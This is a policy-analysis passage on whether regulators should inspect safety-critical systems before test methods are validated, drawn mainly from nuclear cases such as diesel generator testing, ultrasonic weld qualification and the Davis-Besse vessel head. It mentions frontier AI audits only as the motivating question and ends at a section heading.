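# Deferring Audits of Safety-Critical Systems Until Test Methods Are Validated

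## Validated tests and the choice to inspect now or wait

A safety regulator sometimes has to decide whether to order a full inspection of dangerous equipment before anyone has shown that the inspection works. An early inspection can miss defects, flag sound equipment as defective, or cause damage itself. If the regulator waits for a better method, any defects stay in service, and the inspection may never happen. This problem has come up in nuclear power, car safety and chemical testing. Lawmakers now disagree about how to handle it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want independent audits of developers soon, while others want to delay them until the methods improve.

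The emergency diesel generators at American nuclear power stations are a small, well-documented example. A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it has shut down, and when the grid fails, diesel engines on the site must supply it. *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) puts the typical engine at 5,000 to 10,000 horsepower, with two or more generators for each reactor. The generators are almost always idle, so an operator finds out whether one will start by starting it. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the stations, became aware in 1975 that many engines were failing to start, and in August 1977 the agency issued revised guidance on periodic testing. The standard licence conditions called for starts from cold, with the engine reaching full speed in about ten seconds, because designers had to assume that a large coolant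 pipe might break just as the grid failed.

By 1984, NRC staff had concluded that the test was wearing out the engines. In *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), a letter to every operating licensee, they wrote that cold fast starts led to "premature diesel engine degradation". But the agency could hardly stop testing, because the engines had been starting on about 94% of demands, against a goal of 99% for new plants, according to *Item B-56*, its file on diesel reliability.

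### Tests, inspections and audits

A test method is a defined procedure for finding out whether a system has a given property or defect. *Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Inspection means directly examining or testing the equipment or system. Passing an ultrasonic probe over a weld is inspection, and so is starting a standby diesel to see whether it runs.

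An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims, records, practices or systems against stated criteria. It may include inspection, but an auditor can also work entirely from records, such as a power station's test logs. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a third-party assessor as independent of whoever provides the object being assessed and as having no interest in it as a user. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control does not qualify, because ISO counts that work as the provider's own.

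In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published rules, such as the technical specifications in a power station's licence. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. The diesels show that a plant can pass the first and fail the second. In 1983, a compliance auditor at a careful plant would have found a log of punctual cold starts and reported no fault, even though each start shortened the engine's life. Only an adequacy audit would have found the problem, because the rule requiring those starts was itself at fault.

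A compliance auditor needs clear rules and honest records, and can begin work before anyone has validated a test of the equipment. An adequacy auditor needs evidence that the safeguards work, and when that evidence comes from tests, the audit can be no more reliable than the tests. A reason to defer adequacy audits is therefore not necessarily a reason to defer compliance audits.

### What validation involves

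A test method is validated once someone has shown that it gives correct results at a stated rate on cases where the answer is known. Nuclear engineers call such a method "qualified". The *probability of detection* is the chance that the method finds a defect of a given kind and size when one is present. A *false alarm* is a reported defect that does not exist, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items in which the method reports a defect.

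The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on inspecting engines, airframes and vehicles, explains how to measure both rates. The tester first prepares specimens with flaws of known size. These should resemble the real parts in shape, material and surface finish, and their cracks should form much as they would in the field, since otherwise the trial may be "uselessly easy". Next the tester lists everything that might affect the result in practice, such as the sensor, the calibration, dirt on the part and, in many applications most of all, the human inspector. The Department does not accept a trial with only the best inspector. Testers should instead pick inspectors at random from everyone eligible for the job and keep the specimens unfamiliar to them. Nuclear regulators have relied on blind trials for the same reason.

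The Department recommends at least 60 flawed sites for a method that yields only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 for one that also gives the strength of a signal. There should be at least three times as many unflawed sites, to discourage guessing and measure the false alarm rate, so the smallest hit-or-miss trial has 240 sites. A statistician then fits a curve of detection probability against flaw size. The purpose is to find the largest crack that the method can miss, which matters more than the smallest it can sometimes find.

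NASA, the US space agency, has a simpler standard, which requires a given inspector using a given method to show a detection rate above 90%, with 95% confidence, at a single flaw size. The standard demonstration requires 29 flawed specimens. An inspector with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so anyone who falls short of the standard is unlikely to get a perfect score. With 28 specimens the probability would be 5.2%, just over the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Demonstrating a low false alarm rate takes more tests. NASA's examples use a limit of 1%, again at 95% confidence, and by the same arithmetic an inspector with no false alarms would need 299 unflawed sites to demonstrate it.

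By such standards the monthly diesel start was a weak test. Each start showed only whether the engine passed or failed, and both healthy and deteriorating engines pass nearly every time. An engine whose reliability has fallen from 98% to 92% still has a 37% chance of passing twelve monthly starts in a row (0.92¹²). Beckjord, who directed the NRC's research office, reported that a drop of that size could take a year or more to detect, and that even sensitive criteria had only a 60% chance of detecting it.

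### What an inspection can damage

The most obvious harm from testing is wear on equipment. *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994), a filing from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, reprints parts of a 1992 study in which NRC staff reviewed the periodic tests at American reactors. The staff described pumps that operators tested through narrow return lines, at flow rates that didn't suit the pumps, and electronic equipment that wore or broke because technicians kept unplugging it. Some tests also exposed workers to radiation. At one plant, staff in protective clothing had to climb ladders in a radiation area. To check a radiation monitor at another plant, workers had to lower a strong radioactive source to it in heavy shielding.

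A test can also start an accident. Work on turbine valves or control rods could disturb a reactor enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, so operators reduced power beforehand. Some evaluations of AI models, which test what a model can do or tends to do, have likewise harmed outsiders. Testing can also take safety equipment out of use. Under some older licences, when one safety system was out of order, operators had to test other systems every day until it was back in service. The owner of the Vermont Yankee plant calculated that daily testing made the core spray system, which cools the fuel in an emergency, unavailable at least four times as much as monthly testing did, and the diesels about three times as much.

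False alarms lead to needless repairs, and repairs can introduce faults. Beckjord cited data in which failures became more likely even after routine overhauls, and he advised plants against taking engines apart merely to look inside them. The last harm is false reassurance. People who get a clean result from a weak test may relax a precaution that was doing more good than the test, and nobody records this as damage because nothing breaks at that moment.

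The NRC's 1984 letter based its conclusion about harm from the diesel tests on the staff's technical judgement. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, an industry body and a nuclear insurer had voiced similar concerns, and the Swedish authorities had already cut back on fast starts. The best count of failures caused by testing appears in the 1992 study reprinted in *Affected Technical Specification Pages*. Researchers for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had reviewed plants' reports from January 1979 to early 1983 and attributed 70 of 585 failures among 136 diesel generators, a modest 12%, to surveillance testing. The count covers every kind of surveillance test, not only cold fast starts, but it would miss slow wear that nobody connected with a test. Beckjord drew on a larger collection of 1,984 failures between 1965 and 1984, and on a panel of diesel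 experts, and upheld the 1984 conclusion.

By the time of the 1992 staff study, most operators oiled their engines before a test start, and the staff judged that fast starts did little further harm. They considered fast loading the most significant cause of accelerated degradation. Taking an engine from no load to full load within two minutes could wear piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times faster than normal. This conflicts less with Beckjord's account than it seems to, because the tests Beckjord described combined fast starts with fast loading. Engines reached full speed in 10 to 12 seconds and full load by 30 to 45 seconds.

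The NRC's model rule of 1984 kept one ten-second cold start every 184 days, since a real emergency might demand one, and let operators oil and warm the engine before all other test starts. By 1992 the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors allowed oiling before the 184-day start as well. Beckjord wanted to go further and change what the monthly test measured. Operators would bring the engine up to speed over about 30 seconds, load it gradually, and take some 50 readings of its condition three times, which would give 150 data points instead of one pass or fail. His experts thought that this exercised every component adequately, except perhaps the relays that switch on the emergency loads in order. The proposal was expected to cause less damage and give earlier warning, so the NRC had an alternative to both keeping the old test and having no test.

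*Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (NRC, 1994) invited plants to apply to drop their accelerated testing as well. Generator reliability had risen in the meantime, and the NRC put it at 98% across the industry in a summary of its draft guidance. Gentler testing does not account for all of the improvement, since operators and NRC staff had also found and fixed many causes of failed starts.

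### What waiting costs

The most obvious harm from delay is the failures that happen in the meantime. For example, analysts in the NRC file on diesel reliability assumed that a quarter of the engines would improve from 93% to 97% reliability, and estimated that this would lower the frequency of core melts at a pressurised-water reactor by 2.3 in 100,000 per year. They valued the loss of a plant at about $3 billion, so each year without the improvement adds an expected loss of about $69,000 per reactor, excluding harm to the public. These figures are for a repair programme, but a late inspection causes the same kind of loss by delaying repairs.

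Delay can also remove the pressure to develop a test method. Validation requires money, specimens and access to real equipment, and operators control much of this. An operator who expects an inspection on a fixed date has a reason to help develop a test that will not shut the plant over a false alarm. If the inspection is deferred with no end date, the same operator saves money each year the test is late. This argument does not hold everywhere, because a regulator with its own laboratory, or an operator who fears an accident more than an inspection, may continue developing a test despite the deferral.

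Finally, a deferral can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a duty begins "when methods are ready", somebody has to declare them ready, and there is always a further improvement to wait for. A *long-stop date* guards against this by setting a date on which the duty applies whether or not the awaited method or standard is ready. The regulator can also use *sequencing*, which means ordering the duties in time, for instance by having methods developed first, the riskiest units checked next and the rest later. People near the equipment still need protection during the wait. An *interim measure* lowers the risk until the full inspection through a restriction, extra monitoring or a partial check. The NRC recorded its diesel problem as a generic safety issue in 1978 and closed it in 1993. Fifteen years is a long time for a safety question to stay open, but the 1984 letter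 and other steps came during that period, and the engines improved before the issue was closed.

### A rule for choosing

The trade-off can be written in one line of algebra. Suppose a regulator oversees many similar units, some of which have a hidden defect. It can order a crude test now or wait *T* years for a validated one that will find every remaining defect. The values below are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

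| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a unit has the defect | 0.05 |
| *s* | Yearly failure rate of a defective unit | 0.02 |
| *L* | Loss from a failure | 10,000 |
| *d* | Detection rate of the crude test | 0.5 |
| *f* | False alarm rate of the crude test | 0.2 |
| *F* | Cost of a false alarm | 20 |
| *c* | Cost and harm of inspecting one unit | 3 |
| *T* | Years until a proven test exists | to be compared |

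If the regulator waits, the chance that a given unit fails in the meantime is roughly *p·s·T*, and the expected loss is *p·s·L·T*. This holds for small risks; over ten years a defective unit in the example has an 18% chance of failing, and the short formula gives 20%. The crude test finds a fraction *d* of the defects, and the operator repairs them at once, so inspecting now saves *p·d·s·L·T*. Against that stand the cost *c* and the expected cost of a false alarm on a sound unit, (1 − *p*)·*f·F*. The cost of repairing real defects drops out, because the operator would have to pay it anyway once the proven test arrived. Inspecting now therefore pays when

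*p·d·s·L·T* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·F*

With the invented numbers, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 5 for each year of waiting. The right side is 3 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 20, or 6.8. Early inspection is the better choice if the wait will exceed 6.8 ÷ 5 = 1.36 years, about sixteen months.

Early inspection comes out ahead after sixteen months, even though the test is poor, because a failure costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Among 1,000 units, 50 have the defect. The test finds 25 of them and raises 190 false alarms among the 950 sound units. Only 25 of the 215 units with alarms have the defect, so the chance that an alarm is correct, which the Department of Defense calls the positive predictive value, is 12%. A clean result is even less informative, since it lowers the chance of a defect only from 5% to 3.2%.

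Nobody knows *d* and *f* before validation, but a regulator can still use the rule to work out how good the test would have to be. If the wait will last three years and the other values hold, a test that catches more than 23% of defects is worth ordering now. Experts who could not agree on the detection rate might well agree on whether it exceeds 23%. Validation would make the answer much clearer. A test that met NASA's standard, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would justify inspection for any wait longer than about four months.

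If an interim measure, such as running the equipment at lower power, halves the failure rate and stays in place whether or not the regulator inspects, the left side falls to 2.5 a year and the break-even wait doubles to 2.72 years. The regulator can then wait longer for a better test. But if a clean result leads the operator to drop the measure, the test removes half the defects while the units with missed defects go back to failing at the full rate. Expected failures are then the same as under the interim measure without inspection, and the regulator has spent 6.8 per unit without reducing them. In that case early inspection is never worthwhile, however long the wait. In general, replacing the measure with a test is worthwhile only if the share of defects the test catches exceeds the share of failures the measure prevents by enough to cover the cost of the test.

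Regulators do make calculations of this kind, though seldom this exact one. For the diesels, the NRC compared an expected saving of 65,000 man-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose, with a cost of $47.1 million. The result, about 1,400 man-rem per million dollars, indicated medium priority. But the staff raised the issue to high priority because the total risk was large and the improvements would also save the industry an estimated $30 million in accident costs. Subtracting that saving from the cost raises the score to 3,800. The ranking depended on what the analysts chose to count, and anyone who applies the inequality above will have the same difficulty setting *L*.

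### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate rises as cracks grow. If the rate in the example began at 0.02 and rose by 0.02 each year, the break-even wait would shrink from 1.36 years to about 0.93. A regulator who knows that a defect gets worse with age should be more willing to inspect early, and should distrust any estimate of the risk of waiting that is based on the equipment's first years, when failures are less frequent.

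It also leaves out what people learn from imperfect tests. When repair crews open up the 215 units with alarms, they find out which alarms were real. This gives the regulator an estimate of the false alarm rate and 25 genuine defects, which engineers can study and copy in specimens for a proper trial. The regulator does not learn the detection rate, because the 25 missed defects are among the 785 units that passed, and somebody would have to take apart a sample of those units to find them. Early inspection can therefore speed up validation, but it does not replace it.

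The hardest omission is that the rule treats *T* as fixed, although it may depend on the decision itself. Suppose engineers promise a proven test within a year. One year is less than 1.36, so the regulator defers. Deferral eases the pressure on the engineers, and the work takes three years. The expected loss from defects that the crude test would have caught is now 15 per unit, compared with a loss of 6.8 from inspecting, even though the regulator followed the rule correctly. Ordering an inspection can also be a mistake if it delays the better test by tying up the few people able to build it.

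Five questions therefore need an answer in every case of deferral:

1. Was there really no usable method? A method can lack validation and still catch enough defects to be worth using.
2. What protected people meanwhile, and did the protection stay in place until the full inspection?
3. Who had to develop the method, and did they gain or lose by finishing it?
4. What ended the deferral: a finished method, a date in the rules, or an accident?
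5. What did waiting cost, in failures and in defects that grew, and who bore it?

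## Proving ultrasonic inspection of reactor welds

A cracked reactor vessel could burst, so inspectors have to find cracks inside the thick steel without cutting it open. They mostly use ultrasound. In 1970 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published rules for inspecting reactors in service, as Section XI of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Operators followed those rules for about thirty years before the NRC made them prove, for most of the important welds, that the inspections worked.

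### How sound finds a crack

The inspector presses a probe against the steel, and the probe sends in short pulses of sound, usually at a few megahertz (millions of cycles per second). Each pulse travels through the metal as a beam until it meets a boundary, such as the far wall or the face of a crack, and part of it bounces back. The instrument displays the echo's strength and return time. The shear waves often used to inspect welds travel at about 3.2 kilometres per second, so an echo that returns after 50 millionths of a second came from a boundary 80 mm away.

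An echo's timing locates a reflector fairly well, but its strength is a poor guide to the reflector's size. A smooth crack reflects sound like a mirror, and at the wrong angle it sends most of the sound away from the receiver. A dangerous crack can therefore give a fainter echo than a harmless lump of slag. The root of the weld and the vessel's stainless-steel lining (cladding) also give echoes, and the inspector has to decide which echoes come from cracks.

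The result of an ultrasonic inspection depends on the procedure, the equipment and the operator. The procedure sets the beam angles and the weakest echo that counts. Under Section XI of the ASME code, inspectors compared each echo with one from a machined reflector in a calibration block. In practice, the industry usually ignored anything below 50% of that reference. The code required little of the equipment beyond calibration and a linear response. Employers certified their own inspectors, under guidelines that did not require periodic retraining. The NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), a history of the rules and the reasons for them, adds that written procedures rarely told inspectors how to interpret what they saw.

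Section XI adapted its techniques from manufacturing and was based on the assumption that detailed rules would make inspections reliable. Nobody had measured whether they did. The first measurements came from an American industry body, the Pressure Vessel Research Council, whose trials between 1971 and 1978 suggested that experts had been too optimistic. Experience at the plants also lowered confidence. In 1975, leaks from cracked pipes led the NRC to shut down every American boiling-water reactor for inspection, and inspectors later missed large leaking cracks in pipes at Nine Mile Point in New York. However, in an early trial by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), five industry teams examined cracked and sound pipe taken from working plants, and the organisers judged ultrasonic examination viable.

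### The PISC trials

PISC first stood for the Plate Inspection Steering Committee and later for the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Plate inspection programme, PISC* (1979) describes the first trial, in which teams inspected three thick welded plates from 1976 to 1979 using a procedure based on the ASME code. The procedure performed rather poorly, according to Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* (1987), although the organisers could not separate some of the overlapping flaws when scoring the results. Alternative procedures looked more promising.

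The second trial, PISC II, was much larger. Fifty teams from 15 countries inspected four steel assemblies containing 120 defects, most of them imitations of damage that develops in service. Two of the assemblies reproduced reactor nozzles, where a pipe joins the vessel. The teams did not know where the defects were. The inspections took two and a half years. After the last assembly came back in September 1984, the organisers cut up the steel to find out what defects it actually contained.

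Teams using code procedures found more defects, and became better at rejecting those the code did not allow, when they lowered the recording threshold from 50% to 20% of the reference echo. But a lower threshold also picks up many harmless echoes, especially in vessels whose makers had worked to the 50% level. Crutzen therefore suggested that operators might limit the more sensitive search to critical regions, such as the first 25 mm beneath the cladding. Adding a probe with a 70-degree beam also helped with cracks near the surface. A pair of probes at 45 and 70 degrees did about as well as the full code set with the 70-degree probe added. Further probes improved results by a few per cent but led teams to reject more acceptable defects.

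The best teams used special procedures that combined standard probes with newer techniques such as time-of-flight diffraction, in which the inspector times the faint signals from the tips of a crack instead of relying on the strength of the main echo. These teams got nearly perfect results, but most needed several weeks and highly qualified staff to process the data. One team that inspected reactors routinely, up to 20 times a year, scanned a nozzle in less than an hour and still did well.

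Sizing was worse than detection. Inspectors were most likely to underestimate defects of about the critical size, and the hardest case was a smooth, sharp crack at least 25 mm high near the cladding. With the special procedures, adding 3 to 6 mm to every reported size was enough to reject all the defects that needed rejecting. No allowance achieved this with code procedures, because they missed some of those defects entirely. *Evaluation of the Sizing Results of 12 Flaws of the Full Scale Vessel Installation* summarises a similar view from a group that reviewed the programme: the trial contained the ingredients of an effective inspection procedure, but the sizing techniques were generally not effective.

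The most awkward finding for the code was that a team could calibrate its instrument perfectly and still have no assurance of finding the defects that mattered most. The standard calibration blocks contained rounded reflectors, which are easier to find than smooth fatigue cracks. Crutzen concluded that the blocks were suitable for setting up equipment but not for verifying that a procedure worked.

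Most of the defects in PISC II were artificial, and the teams worked in laboratories, where inspectors have more room and less radiation exposure than in a plant. Both conditions probably improved the results. But many teams scanned by hand, while in-service vessel inspections were typically automated, so the trial may have understated the performance of some industrial systems. American evidence on pipes was still consistent with PISC II's results. In a 1981 trial for the NRC, seven field teams performed best on clad ferritic steel, less well on wrought stainless steel and worst on cast stainless steel. Their estimates of crack depth bore little relation to the actual depths.

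### From detailed rules to demonstrations

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which did this research for the NRC, tried to improve inspections by writing better rules. Its researchers gave teams better probes, taught them what echoes from real cracks look like, and told them to evaluate every signal above the background noise. In blind tests afterwards, the teams did hardly any better. The researchers concluded that nobody could write down precisely how to tell a crack from a harmless echo, and that a regulator should test whether inspectors could tell the difference.

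In October 1984 the NRC discussed draft qualification requirements, and the next month it presented them to industry at a workshop with more than 60 participants. The participants agreed that inspections needed major improvement, but the industry and code representatives asked the NRC to let ASME write the requirements instead of issuing its own guide. ASME's committees published them in 1989 as Appendix VIII, "Performance Demonstration for Ultrasonic Examination Systems". Under Appendix VIII, an organisation can choose much of its own method, including how it calibrates, provided that the procedure, equipment and inspectors together pass a blind test on specimens with flaws. American utilities began building a joint testing programme, run by EPRI, in 1991.

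Meanwhile, the NRC kept the existing code inspections in force and added a partial check where the danger was clearest. After a 1983 bulletin, inspectors looking for stress corrosion cracks in the pipes of boiling-water reactors had to demonstrate their skill. This interim programme tested only the inspectors, not their procedures or equipment. It continued in modified form until January 1997, when the utilities' programme absorbed it.

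Publication in the code did not by itself bind every plant. Operators normally updated their inspection programmes every ten years, so a plant that had just updated could have waited most of a decade. The NRC's *Industry Codes and Standards; Amended Requirements* (1999) shortened the wait by requiring faster implementation, beginning six months after the rule took effect. Ordinary pipe welds and bolts came first, in May 2000, followed by the main vessel welds that November. The deadline for the last group, which included nozzles and welds between different metals, was November 2002.

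The requirements for welds between different metals were close to taking effect when inspectors at the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina faced a cracked weld of that kind in a leaking reactor pipe. Because the failure came first, the testers could use it to help decide which flaws their specimens should contain. Equipment in service thus provided information that the validation programme lacked, but through an expensive failure.

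### What a pass proves

Under NASA's standard, 29 detections out of 29 support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. At the same confidence, *n* detections out of *n* support a minimum rate of 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 74% for ten cracks and just over 90% for 29. If the inspector misses one crack, the test must include 46 cracks to support the same claim.

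The calculation assumes that the cracks are equally hard to find and that the inspector gets one attempt. If an inspector who finds 90% of cracks gets a second attempt on fresh specimens, the chance of passing at least once rises from 4.7% to 9.2%, so a pass no longer gives 95% confidence.

A strict test also fails good inspectors. Someone who finds 95% of cracks would fail a 29-of-29 test more than three times out of four. The ASME group considered tests that would give firm confidence limits for every inspector but rejected them as too expensive, partly because realistic specimens of reactor vessels cost so much. It instead chose shorter tests by calculating how often good and bad inspectors would pass. The table gives these chances for several tests, calculated with the binomial formula.

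| Cracks found to pass | True rate 50% | True rate 70% | True rate 90% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 93% | 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 15% | 74% | 91% |
| 29 of 29 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.7% | 23% |

A test that requires finding at least eight of ten cracks fails most inspectors who detect only half of them, but it passes 38% of those who miss three in ten. A score of eight alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that an inspector's detection rate is at least about 49%. The candidate must also avoid too many false alarms on unflawed lengths of weld, and the chance of passing overall is the product of the two chances. For pipe welds between different metals, the test must include at least one and a half unflawed lengths for each flawed one, compared with two for ordinary stainless pipe. The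 code allows the lower ratio because suitable material was scarce.

The short personal test makes sense only alongside a larger test of the procedure itself. Before inspectors use a procedure, it must detect every flaw in a set of 30 or more. Detecting 30 out of 30 in a single blind attempt would satisfy NASA's standard. Appendix VIII is looser, because developers can improve a procedure that fails or list the flaws it cannot detect as limitations, and because the specimens mix deep and shallow flaws. Still, a procedure that has passed is a sound one for a trained inspector to follow.

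Candidates' training also affects the share of weak inspectors among those who pass. Suppose 90% of candidates can find 95% of cracks and the other 10% can find only half. If passing requires finding at least 8 of 10 cracks, about 0.6% of those who pass are weak inspectors. If half of the candidates are weak, the figure rises to about 5% with the same test. The NRC's history therefore recommends that candidates prove their training and experience before taking the test.

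### The European approach

European regulators and operators developed a different approach through the European Network for Inspection Qualification (ENIQ). An organisation that wants to qualify an inspection writes a technical justification, which sets out the evidence that the method will find and size the relevant defects. This evidence can include physical reasoning, computer models and results from earlier trials. Inspectors then try the method on test pieces, either knowing what defects the pieces contain (an open trial) or not (a blind trial). An independent qualification body reviews the justification and the trial results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

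A written technical justification fits the lessons of PISC II, after which Crutzen called for mathematical models and for validation centred on the most difficult cracks. It can also cover cases where nobody can build enough specimens. If a model predicts that detection is hardest at a certain depth and angle, three test pieces with that crack may be more informative than 29 with easier ones. But the argument depends on the quality of the model and the reviewers. A blind trial doesn't depend on anyone understanding the physics, so it protects against errors that even a well-written justification can contain.

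### Whether inspections improved

Detection of cracks in wrought stainless steel pipes improved over the following two decades. The NRC had its researchers make the results of three trials held between 1981 and 1990 comparable. The 1981 teams did worst. The 1985 teams did somewhat better, which the NRC's later history attributes to the interim demonstrations, and the 1990 teams did better again except on very small flaws. Candidates in the utilities' programme up to 2001 outperformed all three groups, even when analysts included those who failed. Counting only those who passed could have overstated candidates' skill, because some may have passed partly by luck.

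The comparison is still imperfect because the trials used different specimens, and people in an examination room probably take more care than they do on their twentieth weld of a shift. Most of the history's writers also came from the laboratory that had proposed performance demonstration. Other evidence supports their conclusion, though. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported a later blind trial in which 14 of 17 teams found every defect and the other three missed defects between 2.5 and 13.5 mm deep, a better result than in comparable PISC II trials a decade earlier. For reactor vessels, EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation*, an analysis of demonstration results, puts the chance of correctly rejecting larger flaws above 99%, even though inspectors tend to undersize them. Inspectors tended to oversize small flaws, which costs the owner money but errs on the safe side.

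Qualified inspections could still fail. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, inspectors missed stress corrosion cracks in a weld between different metals, and workers discovered five cracks only when they prepared the weld for a reinforcing layer. The NRC's history lists problems with the probe, the manual scanning, the site's own mock-up and the technical justification. Elsewhere, inspectors had apparently mistaken harmless manufacturing flaws for cracks, which led to expensive and unnecessary repairs.

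Inspections continued while parts of the validation were incomplete. For welds between different metals, the code allowed an average error of 3 mm in measuring a crack's depth, and by 2013 no procedure applied from inside the pipe had met that limit. Evidence that the artificial flaws for these welds resembled real ones was in an EPRI report priced at $142,500, which had not been reviewed for the NRC's history. In 2012 the NRC and organisations in five other countries began another set of open and blind trials, because leaks had exposed cracking in nickel-alloy welds that needed further study.

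### Cast stainless steel

Cast austenitic stainless steel, which some reactors have in their main coolant pipes, was the exception to the 1999 timetable. As the steel cools in its mould, it can form grains several millimetres across or larger. Sound travels through each grain at different speeds in different directions, so the beam bends and scatters as it passes between grains. The scattering is severe for a 2 MHz shear wave because its wavelength, about 1.6 mm, is similar to the grain size. This weakens the echo from a crack and increases the background noise. Inspectors can lower the frequency to produce longer waves that pass through more easily, but these also blur small cracks.

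Researchers had known about the problem since at least the 1981 trial. From 1986, the third PISC programme returned to it in separate studies of stainless steel welds. *Main results of the PISC III capability studies on cast-to-cast austenitic steel welds* describes one that used three cast-to-cast assemblies with fatigue cracks, welding defects and artificial notches. The assemblies also contained unintended flaws, which complicate scoring because a defect reported in supposedly sound metal may be real. These flaws may also explain why good specimens of cast steel were hard to obtain.

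Appendix VIII has a supplement for each kind of component, and Supplement 9 covers cast pipe welds. In 2013, twenty-four years after ASME first published the appendix, Supplement 9 was still listed as "In the course of preparation", while every other supplement in force had been implemented. According to the NRC's history, reliable methods had been slow to develop, although low-frequency phased arrays, probes that use many small elements to steer the beam electronically, had recently shown some success.

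Operators kept examining cast welds under older prescriptive rules, which did not require them to demonstrate that they could find cracks. Engineers call this a best-effort examination. A clean result is weak evidence that a weld has no cracks. It can still be useful, since an inspector may notice a large crack, but treating the weld as if it had passed a qualified inspection would be a mistake.

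The other substitute was flaw tolerance analysis, in which engineers calculate how large a crack the pipe could withstand and how long a smaller one would take to reach that size. NRC guidance on extending plant licences accepted this analysis for cast parts as an alternative to qualified inspection. As an invented example, suppose a pipe can withstand a crack 25 mm deep and cracks grow by 1 mm a year. A clean result gives 15 years of assurance if inspectors can reliably find cracks 10 mm deep, but only five if cracks must be 20 mm deep to be found reliably. Test developers can use the same calculation to work out how sensitive a test must be. The analysis is weakened by its reliance on an assumed starting size and growth rate. Cast steel also becomes more brittle after years at high temperature, which reduces the size of crack it can withstand.

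By 2013 an ASME task group had decided to write requirements first for pipe walls thinner than 1.6 inches (about 41 mm), because research had shown that inspections of these could work, and to leave thicker walls for later. It expected to add better prescriptive instructions to the code immediately. In 2017 the NRC accepted an ASME procedure for examining cast pipe welds from the outside, on conditions that included using low-frequency phased arrays and recording the probe's position. This improved the examination but did not require inspectors to pass an Appendix VIII test on cast steel. ASME may have completed the supplement since then.

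The 1999 rule set no date for Supplement 9 because there was nothing to implement, so operators of cast pipes had no deadline. The physics of inspecting these pipes would have caused some delay anyway, but a deadline could have made operators choose between qualifying an inspection, replacing the pipe and accepting stricter assumptions about hidden cracks. Without one, they could keep combining a weak inspection with a calculation, and they had less reason to pay for the specimens and research that a validated method required.

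## Cracked reactor vessel heads and Davis-Besse

Cast pipes went without a proper inspection because the available methods did not work on the metal. By contrast, from the early 1990s inspectors could find cracks in the tubes that pass through the head of a pressurised-water reactor. France required them to look for these cracks at every refuelling, but the United States did not. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded the head through to its thin inner lining. Less than four months earlier, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection and then put it aside.

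The head is the steel cap bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse it was 168 mm thick and lined with stainless steel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it to hold the drives for the control rods. Each nozzle was made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy, and was welded to the inner surface of the head.

Alloy 600 can crack when it is under stress in hot reactor coolant, a process called stress corrosion cracking. An axial crack runs along the nozzle and may leak. A circumferential crack runs around the nozzle and is more dangerous, because if it grows far enough, the pressure can eject the nozzle and leave a hole through which coolant escapes. Leaks are also dangerous because the coolant contains boric acid, which operators add to control the nuclear reaction, and wet boric acid corrodes the carbon steel of the head.

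### French and American responses to the first cracks

In September 1991 the French operator, Électricité de France, found a leaking nozzle during a ten-yearly pressure test at its Bugey 3 reactor near Lyon. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the Davis-Besse case by the US Government Accountability Office, France then required the operator to remove insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. A head with any sign of cracking needed even more frequent inspections, which cost so much that the operator preferred to replace the head. Japan replaced the heads it thought most likely to crack, even though no one had yet found cracks in them.

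The NRC considered the cracks less serious because they ran along the nozzles, grew slowly and were in a tough metal. In an internal memo of December 1994, it recognised that coolant leaking through a crack could corrode the head. But some analyses indicated that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, so the NRC did not treat cracking as a short-term safety issue. This reasoning would have been sound if somebody was going to look at the bare steel within six years of the first leak, but American rules did not require anyone to do so.

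In April 1997 the NRC issued Generic Letter 97-01, asking operators how they had inspected their nozzles and what they planned to do next. A generic letter obliges operators to answer but not to inspect. They answered largely through industry groups, whose engineers had built models that ranked plants by how soon their nozzles were likely to crack. A few plants near the top of the ranking would inspect, and the results would guide the others. The NRC reviewed the answers and concluded that existing inspections were sufficient. It asked for nothing more on nozzle cracking until 2001, and GAO found that the NRC never checked whether Davis-Besse had plans for better inspections.

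Ranking plants by heat and operating time is a sensible way to decide which to inspect first, because both promote this kind of cracking. But the ranking doesn't show when serious cracks will begin. Engineers have to learn that from inspections, which were voluntary and few under the 1997 letter.

### Oconee and Bulletin 2001-01

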